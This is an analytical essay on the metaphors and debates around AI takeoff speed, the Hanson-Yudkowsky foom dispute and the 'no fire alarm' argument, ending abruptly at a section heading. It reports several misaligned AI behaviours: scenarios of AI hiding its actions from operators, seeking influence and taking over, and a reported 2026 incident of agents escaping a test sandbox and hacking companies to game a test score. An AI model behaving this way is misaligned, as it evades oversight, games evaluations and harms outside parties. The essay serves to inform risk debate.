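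"Explosion" also implies an ignition point, before which little happens. Good's phrase "good enough", describing a machine, suggests such a point, but AI can take over research one task at a time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists some early cases of this, including AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code for new AI systems.

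The word "explosion" also implies suddenness, but the feedback argument doesn't determine the speed without values for r and the generation time. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later had a dispute that centred on how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

The word "explosion" also suggests destruction, which makes it easy to skip a premise. Growth in capability is not in itself a harm, and Good thought in 1959 that the outcome might be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. An argument that fast growth will lead to catastrophe needs a separate premise about what the machines will aim at. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes Bostrom comparing humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to small children playing with a bomb. A bomb is dangerous without having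 any aims, so readers can accept the comparison without considering what the machines will aim at.

Finally, no one can correct a mistake after a bomb detonates, but operators can control the same kind of chain reaction in a reactor. They use neutron-absorbing rods to keep the average number of successors at one. They have time to do this because a small share of the neutrons appear seconds late, which lengthens the average generation time. Someone who pictures Turing's pile could therefore look for control rods, while someone who pictures a bomb would concentrate on not setting it off.

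With these additions, the feedback argument becomes a specific threat model. The first machine to cross the threshold improves itself, or designs successors, faster than people can respond, so if its aims are wrong, nobody can correct them later. The remedy is to solve the problem of control beforehand. Good drew this conclusion in the same paragraph as the explosion, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Laws that respond to accidents would be of little use in this scenario, because the first serious accident might be irreversible.

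There is some evidence that the threat model influenced philanthropy. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says the idea of rapid self-improvement had a significant effect through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. It helped shift giving from global health towards preventing catastrophes, including those that self-improving AI might cause. Thorstad is a critic of the idea and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its influence. But the claim is about the whole hypothesis rather than Good's metaphor, and donors convinced by the feedback argument might have given the same amounts if Good had chosen a less dramatic name.

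### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but disputes the explosion that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis requires very fast growth that lasts through several orders of magnitude. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosophical defence of Good's argument, considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes 20 years. In Bostrom's much faster model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

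Thorstad argues that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and that it is not enough to show such growth is possible. Past acceleration is a poor guide to the future because fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. But demographers have projected a peak of about 11 billion around 2100.

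The more specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's own metaphor is a pond from which someone keeps taking fish. The careless fish in the shallows are caught first, and those left are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, and they needed huge increases in labour and money to maintain that pace.

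The pond metaphor is a good corrective to the explosion metaphor because it highlights a difficulty that Good's paragraph leaves out. But it obscures the feedback, in which each catch adds more anglers, and the outcome depends on whether the number of anglers grows faster than the fishing gets harder. Ord shows this with a standard model from the economics of growth, in which technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). Here L is the number of researchers, λ is at most one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, even exponential growth is impossible. But if AI systems are the researchers and A is their efficiency, then L rises in proportion to A, and the rate of improvement becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater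 than β, which is the same threshold as r = 1.

Thorstad's example of chips fits this reply. Chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so research effort had to grow about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the pace. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which means r was about 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas were becoming much harder to find. So falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion. The example does not show that AI software has a similar r, however. Chip-making also depends on factories and capital, which more researchers cannot replace, and the same may be true of the computers on which AI systems run their experiments.

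The objection that rapid growth cannot last is also weaker than the population example suggests. Ord points out that hardly anyone who uses these models expects capability to become infinite. They expect the model to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential model of population growth does when the population runs out of room. If capability grows a thousandfold in the brief period before the model fails, the eventual plateau will be little comfort to the people living through that growth.

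Thorstad's position on the burden of proof is more convincing. The survey of AI researchers suggests that many do not find the feedback argument extraordinary, but it measures opinion, and its question concerned faster technological progress, not machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. It is also unclear what units such a claim would use. Thorstad asks what it could mean for artificial intelligence to have grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

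### Growth that comes in steps

Ord accepts that advances in AI could speed up further AI research, but doubts that the most extreme version, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, is likely. The formulas above treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system usually has to finish its work on a successor before the successor can help, so progress comes in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen by any given date. Capability then cannot become infinite, however much each step adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

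For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the steps must get shorter quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the steps took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity even if each step multiplied capability by an enormous factor.

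Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it (the tools and instructions it works with) in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore finds a path with several phases plausible:

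- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth accelerates.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An intelligence explosion might stop far below the limits of intelligence. Growth could stall because of the type of chip or algorithm, a lack of training data, or some flaw in the AI system that started the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

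Ord warns that the process could still speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond, that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors, and that a lead of a few months could become decisive. But a process with phases offers more places to intervene than a bomb does. Ord lists measures such as close monitoring, a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on some methods. Ord also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, because these largely determine how explosive the growth can be.

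In the lecture that introduced the intelligence explosion, Good expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

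## The dispute over fast and slow takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks about the intelligence explosion on a blog they shared. Hanson studied how economies grow. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and their in-person debate from 2011.

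"Foom", which imitates the sound of something igniting, was their name for a fast, local rise in capability. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours and "local" to mean within one AI system. That system would end up far cleverer than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. It might, for example, order custom proteins over the internet and build molecular machines from them. According to *Tracing the steps*, by 2011 he was describing the starting point as "a brain in a box in a basement".

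Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local", so the word "foom" is misleading when it suggests that the two disagreed about speed. Hanson thought the world economy might one day double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, or even every week. He expected many firms and people to share in that growth, and thought digital copies of human brains would probably drive it.

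### A uranium pile or a city

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be redesigning itself, which neither natural selection, in designing brains, nor brains, in designing tools, had done much. He expected this feedback loop either to fizzle out or to run away. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, and then has nothing left to gain. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that modified its own rules, also stalled. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky compared to flying through a keyhole.

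The range of conditions that would produce a gradual takeoff may be wider than Eliezer Yudkowsky thought. In a simple feedback model, growth just below the threshold looks much like growth just above it, and neither fizzles nor explodes.

Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution was stronger. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans can build rockets, which is far beyond the ability of chimpanzees. Natural selection produced the necessary changes without foresight, within a few million years, and he saw no sign that improvements became harder to find along the way. He inferred that a small change in a mind's design can produce a huge gain in ability.

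He also returned to Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, which can pass its critical size when someone adds more uranium. Similarly, an AI that was improving too slowly to matter might cross a threshold without any new idea, by renting more computers or taking over badly defended ones.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve those same tools until the company can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a business plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same of an AI project. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were years ahead of everyone else and working on the right thing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s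 and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

In 2010 Hanson made the same point by comparing a mind to a city. New York is enormously valuable, and nobody fully understands why it works. In principle, someone who found a deep theory of cities might design a far better one, attract everybody to it and grow rich enough to rule the world. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thought a mind did too.

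Hanson's third comparison was with economic history. Growth had sped up greatly three times in the past two million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans shared almost nothing with their rivals, but neighbours could copy the innovators in farming and industry, so latecomers also gained. If AI followed the pattern of those later two transitions, a leader's discoveries would leak out before the leader could dominate.

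Hanson and Yudkowsky both argued from very few cases. Hanson relied on three transitions, and Yudkowsky thought that only two events, the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, were at all comparable to self-improving AI. Yudkowsky later complained that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite analogy. Hanson replied that he preferred concepts that economists had already tested on other problems. That rule is reasonable, but it helps little if the new case really is different.

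Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to a better brain design, and Hanson to language and culture, which let people accumulate and share innovations but may bring little benefit until a species has enough of them. Each could therefore use the comparison to support his own view of AI, Yudkowsky's that a single project could pull far ahead and Hanson's that progress would come from a wide community.

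By 2011 Hanson had stated the underlying question without a metaphor, asking whether intelligence comes mostly from a few powerful insights into how to build a mind or from a vast store of knowledge and small improvements. The uranium metaphor fits the first answer, and the city metaphor fits the second. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person that year, and many more of the audience were undecided afterwards than before. Support for Yudkowsky fell from 45 people to 32, and support for Hanson fell from 40 to 33.

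### From a fast takeoff to world domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a standard vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted takeoffs by how long they last.

| Class | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out policies, train experts and build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, but with little time to analyse or test anything |
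| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Depend on preparations they have already made |

Bostrom connected the length of a takeoff to the distribution of power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In outline, the argument from a fast takeoff to such an advantage has four steps:

1. The leading project in a new technology is usually months or years ahead of the next.
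2. If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader completes it before the runner-up has begun.
3. A superintelligence is worth more than everything its rivals have.
4. The first project, or the AI it has built, can therefore dominate everyone else.

The first step fails if rivals can copy or steal the leader's work, which is why Hanson cared so much about leaks. The third step assumes that intelligence quickly turns into physical power. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start with a few mail-order proteins, Hanson was amazed at the idea that a week-old machine could use them to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world.

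Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about takeoff speed became one about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

A long takeoff might also leave one side dominant. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. At 50 times the speed, a one-year lead would be worth 50 years of industrial progress, roughly the difference between an army of 1850 and an army of 1900. However, the leader would have to keep its lead as progress accelerates, and spying and imitation may speed up too. The argument's author later found an important flaw in one part of it and published a revised version.

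Hanson also worried that people can turn almost any contest into winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. If a project announces that its AI will take over the world, its rivals may regard the announcement as an act of war, even if no AI could do so. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depended on the technology, not on anyone's attitude. He thought AI contained "upward cliffs", discoveries that would give one party the option of taking over even if everybody had cooperated until then. Both can be right, because belief in such a cliff could start a fight whether or not the cliff exists. The idea of a decisive lead later entered American arguments about competition with China.

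### What Christiano meant by "slow"

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the best-known definition of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff, but the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Alexander describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradual side.

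To double in four years, an economy must grow about 19% a year. Starting from 100, it reaches 119, 141, 168 and then 200. Doubling in one year requires growth of 100%.

| Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3%, about the recent world rate | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest period of global growth in history. The United States grew at 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, while mobilising for war, but the world as a whole has never grown nearly that fast. Bostrom would have classed a takeoff of a few years as moderate rather than slow.

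Even the years before the one-year doubling might not feel gradual. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI output triples every year and AI can do everything people do, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 100.

| Start of year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
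| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so this only just qualifies as a slow takeoff. Yet at the start of the second year AI adds less than 4% to the economy, and three years later it produces as much as all of humanity. A legislature that needed five years to pass a law would have to start when the economic effect was barely visible.

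*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the word "slow" leads newcomers to confuse how smooth progress will be with when it will happen, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to show that a smooth takeoff can still be steep. Each point on the mountain is only slightly higher than its neighbour, but nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He put the chance that a takeoff without any discontinuity would last less than a year at about 15%.

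### The argument about near misses

Christiano expected a smooth takeoff mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, which would already be powerful enough to transform the economy and warfare before incredibly powerful AI appeared.

The obvious objection to a gradual takeoff is that chimpanzees are similar to humans but did not build a civilisation only slightly worse than ours. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that this suggests some "secret sauce" of intelligence that brings rapid progress to whoever finds it. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness, so their ability to do science could change abruptly. AI companies try to make their products useful, so usefulness should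 rise more smoothly.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online, Yudkowsky went through it line by line. He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that they must have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. And no earlier company, he said, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

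Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic output. He argued that regulators and slow institutions would delay its use, as they had delayed vaccines that scientists could design in a day. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky said he instead expected 5% growth and then everyone to die suddenly, with no economic boom in between.

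These examples show that a small technical step can have a large effect, but Yudkowsky picked them for that purpose, so they do not show how often it happens. Christiano's argument also depends on what people are trying to improve. If thousands of engineers get paid for each small gain in usefulness, they will probably find and sell many of the intermediate versions. Those versions might still not spread widely enough to double the world economy in four years. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that humanity could pass a point of no return before growth accelerates, in which case GDP would be a poor warning sign even in a smooth takeoff.

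The first nuclear pile offers some support to both sides. Enrico Fermi's team built it layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went and calculated beforehand when it would become critical. They had a series of near misses to learn from, as Christiano would expect, but they also had a theory for interpreting them.

### Theory first, or trial and correction

The two pictures favoured different kinds of safety research. If one system will go from harmless to unstoppable within days, researchers must finish the essential work before anyone switches it on. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a "Friendly AI" whose designers understood it well enough to guarantee its values through a billion rounds of self-modification. He thought that tests could not provide that guarantee and that one mistake could be fatal.

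If progress is smooth, researchers can study each generation of systems and fix its flaws in the next. When users find a way to make a chatbot ignore its rules, developers already patch the weakness, and the next model is a little harder to manipulate this way. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every such weakness in advance.

A gradual takeoff adds a difficulty for safety research. One safe AI might only have to stop people from building dangerous ones in a fast takeoff, but in a slower one it would have to compete for years with systems whose makers had put nothing into safety. A safety method that made AI much less useful would lose that competition, so researchers have a reason to look for methods that keep AI useful and work on the systems companies sell.

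Trial and correction also works only if people can see the failures. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one able to hide everything could strike. A tiny increase in ability might therefore lead to an enormous change in behaviour. Until then, a system that had learned to avoid whatever its operators disliked would look well behaved. He also doubted that public warnings would help, because governments had shown alarm during the Covid pandemic without adopting the measures he thought obvious.

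Christiano shared part of this worry. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he rejected the usual image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and described two other scenarios instead.

In the first story, civilisation goes out "with a whimper". AI is good at pursuing measurable goals, so police forces use it to reduce reported crime and companies use it to raise profits. This works for a while, but later the police hide information and suppress complaints, and the companies manipulate their customers. People notice that something is wrong, but the systems have become too complicated for them to correct, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that the world has gone wrong. This story resembles what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

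In the second scenario, civilisation goes out "with a bang". Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would perform well in tests because doing so would gain them influence. They would remain useful as long as people could recover from a widespread failure. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems might stop cooperating. The disruption would push others into situations they had not been trained for, and the failures would spread until people permanently lost control.

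In both stories, many people and companies are already using AI, so the sudden catastrophe arises from a gradual rollout. Christiano added that handling small failures well might even prevent the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning. How fast AI improves therefore does not determine how fast things go wrong, although the terms "explosion" and "slow takeoff" both encourage people to treat the two speeds as the same.

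### Did beliefs about takeoff decide the research?

Yudkowsky's early career suggests that belief in an intelligence explosion was not enough to make someone worry about AI. In 1996 he was already asking what would happen once computers did the research that improved computers. The institute he founded in 2000 at first aimed to bring such AI about sooner, and over the next few years he turned to the problem of its values. He still believed in runaway progress, but he reversed his policy as his view of what a superintelligence would want changed.

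Once he expected it to be dangerous by default, the fast picture did affect the research he favoured, because it led him to want the work done early and not to rely on learning from mistakes. Hanson's response is good evidence that the probability of foom also mattered. He agreed that someone should work on Friendly AI even if the chance was small, but feared that people who overestimated the chance would neglect other problems. He asked whether there was a way to "delay thinking on your problem until after it appears", because answering an unlikely problem early would take a lot of resources.

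The link is weaker in Christiano's case. He called the takeoff dispute strategically relevant because he imagined people making decisions about AGI in a world that weaker AI had already thrown into turmoil, while others imagined a world much like that of 2018. But in 2019 he wrote that a fast takeoff would leave the basic problems essentially the same and move them from society at large into a single laboratory. A researcher who believes that has less reason to choose a programme based on takeoff speed. In the discussion of his 2018 essay, one participant advised against collecting plans that each work in only one simple scenario, since the real world would probably fit none of them.

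Timing is another possible explanation. In 2008 there were no powerful general systems to experiment on, so anyone who wanted to work on their safety had to do theory. Ten years later there were large neural networks, and many new researchers had trained in machine learning, where people learn by running experiments. They might have preferred trial and correction whatever they thought about takeoff. Beliefs about takeoff probably influenced how urgent the theoretical work seemed and how far researchers trusted tests, but they were one cause among several. The words "foom" and "slow" were mostly short names for views that people held for other reasons.

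### How the predictions have held up

Large AI systems need huge amounts of data and computing power. This is closer to what Hanson expected in 2011, which was that capable AI would depend more on knowledge and computing resources than on clever design. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He has since acknowledged that AI in the 2010s became more general sooner and faster than he had suggested to Hanson.

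Hanson was wrong about some things. He expected digital copies of human brains to come first, and they have not. He also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky called it hopeless, and it played no part in the later advances. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares many of these side predictions, but none of them tests the main claim, about what happens when AI can do most of the research on its successors.

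AI revenue provides a more direct test. Suppose someone who believes in a fast takeoff expects it to begin when AI is earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. AI revenue has since passed $10 billion without a fast takeoff, which rules out the first three steps, or half of that person's original scenarios. This should move people some way towards the gradual view, although Yudkowsky never committed himself to such a range, and the remaining scenarios include fast takeoffs that begin when AI is already a very large industry.

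By 2025 the original scenario had become less common among researchers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the alignment researcher Byrnes (2025) recalled that "a decade or two ago" people often discussed a small team whose system would use very little computing power and go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or weeks. Byrnes still takes this scenario seriously because he expects a new kind of AI to replace today's language models.

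Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as the basement scenario came to seem less likely. In a 2026 discussion with the philosopher Max More, he said the plan had been to build a friendly AI from scratch with a clean design, but the field had gone straight to methods whose results nobody understands. He did not take the gradual arrival of these systems as a sign that people were learning to control them.

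It is too early to settle the dispute by Christiano's criterion. Some commentators believe that his slow takeoff has already begun. Others reply that superintelligence will arrive before weaker systems have spread far enough to double the economy, which would make the takeoff fast by his definition. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, which is consistent with both the start of a slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end.

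## The claim that there is no fire alarm for AGI

The dispute about takeoff was partly about how much time people would have to prepare. Yudkowsky also doubted that they would use that time. In a 2017 essay, he argued that many people were waiting for a "fire alarm", an event that would make it clear that AGI was close and its dangers deserved work, and that no such event would come.

The metaphor rests on Yudkowsky's view that a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave. Most people would say that an alarm informs them of a fire, but he thought it weak evidence of one. He could not remember an alarm in his own life that had signaled a real fire, and smoke from under a door is a better sign. Everyone who hears an alarm knows that the others have heard it too, which philosophers call common knowledge, so nobody who walks out looks like a coward.

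### The room full of smoke

Yudkowsky's evidence was a well-known social psychology experiment. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and then let in smoke through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, 10% responded.

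A group of three students should have been more likely to respond than a student alone. If each had kept the 75% chance of responding that a student had alone, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky's explanation was that people are embarrassed to look frightened, so each person acts calm, watches the others and sees only calm. He thought people then mistake their embarrassment for doubt about the danger.

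The students gave a different account, which Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, quotes in a reply to Yudkowsky (Grace, 2021). Those who had kept quiet all said they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latane and Darley leaned towards the view that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them are relaxed.

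If shame holds people back, they need permission to act, but if they have misread the situation, they need better evidence, and on Yudkowsky's account an alarm provides very little evidence. Grace also points out that the smoke was harmless. The students who stayed in their seats were right, so the experiment cannot show that groups judge real dangers worse than individuals do.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

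Yudkowsky gave several reasons why no advance in AI would settle whether AGI is near. Inventions often seem remote until just before they arrive, even to the inventors, and people further from the work know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

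Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels, even though work at the frontier always feels hard and the tools keep improving. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that confident forecasts of a distant AGI were not based on any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. In a survey of 352 researchers, the typical forecast for the automation of all work was 121 years when the question mentioned "occupations" and 44 years when it mentioned "tasks".

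Finally, people can interpret each AI success in two ways. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than it had seemed. Yudkowsky therefore expected the signs of approaching AGI, the smoke in his metaphor, to remain disputable to the end, with some experts always ready to explain them away.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that people should act before there is agreement. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien fleet due to land in thirty years and people start planning at once. He advised anyone who meant to work on AI safety "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, because people who postpone something once tend to postpone it again. He had noticed that donors to his institute who planned to give "next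 year" often had the same plan a year later.

This argument counters one excuse for inaction, that the time to act will be obvious. It does not show that the danger is real or near, and someone with good reasons to think AGI is a century away could accept the whole argument and still do nothing. It also offers little guidance on what to do. People who hear a fire alarm know to go outside, but there is no equally obvious response to AI risk.

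### Grace's reply

Grace agreed that fear of looking foolish makes people too slow to respond to risks, but disagreed that they need a single event to free them from that fear. She began by pointing out that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the person surrounded by actors still did not leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and moved readily once somebody in a vest told them to.

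Grace suspects that fire alarms work in ordinary ways, by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise and, in a school or dormitory, ensuring that someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason to cite besides their own fear. None of this requires everyone to be convinced at the same moment, and weaker signals can have some of the same effects. In 2021, a worried person could already mention that AI was writing code, or that the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

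Her other evidence is that people have taken many risks seriously without any one alarm:

- In 1976 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans followed. But a smaller group of worried people had prompted the investigation.
- Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a few people and grew until scientists met at Asilomar to discuss it. Some colleagues objected to the end.
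- Climate change has had dozens of supposed alarms, and people still disagree about it.

The bombing of Hiroshima may be the closest the whole world has come to recognising a danger at once. Yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

Grace describes a gradual escalation instead of an alarm. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person goes to look, and the first to leave makes it less embarrassing for the next. Those outside may then become a group with its own loyalties, so that staying or leaving becomes a matter of taking sides. This describes how concern usually spreads better than Yudkowsky's account does. The process may still be too slow, and Grace admits that it does not look obviously adequate.

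### Warning shots and alarms that people build

Writers often pair the fire alarm with a different metaphor, the warning shot, meaning an incident that does little damage but reveals a danger while there is still time to respond. Such an incident provides evidence of the danger, whereas Yudkowsky's alarm makes it socially acceptable to act, and an incident can do one without the other. The term comes from naval and military practice, where someone fires on purpose and the next shot may hit. An AI accident is not a deliberate warning, and a small failure won't necessarily come before a large one.

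In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models at about the same time, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their tests. On September 3 the sponsors of three state AI laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the OpenAI incident would be easy to dismiss because it had hurt nobody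 and cost little. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. People can dispute this inference from a small event to a large one, as Yudkowsky predicted they would.

Grace's most useful observation may be that people build fire alarms. They choose in advance how much smoke will set off the alarm and teach everyone what the sound means. People who write a rule long before an emergency don't look frightened, and neither do those who follow it later.

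The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies work like fire alarms. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. When tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, staff don't have to argue from scratch about whether worry is reasonable. However, the company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy, whereas landlords can't rewrite the rules for smoke detectors. Some thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected rather than what it had already observed. *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026), an editorial in the Lebanese news outlet Ya Libnan, asks governments and laboratories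 to agree on thresholds together. Crossing one would automatically trigger independent inspection and, if necessary, a temporary halt in training.

### Fire as a gift

People also compare AI to fire in a much more positive way. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called AI more profound than fire or electricity. In this comparison, fire is something people learned to use for warmth, cooking and making metal tools. The comparison allows for danger, since fire burns people, but implies that the benefits are too great to give up. It favours adopting AI and adding safety rules as people learn from accidents.

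In Yudkowsky's metaphor, the fire is in the wrong place, and the only sensible response is to get away from it. In Pichai's, fire is more like a lit stove, which is no reason to leave the building. Fire is as flexible a metaphor here as in the Covid-19 news that Semino studied. The two uses differ in whether anyone has the fire under control, and neither metaphor can establish whether AI is under control.

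### September 2026 as a test

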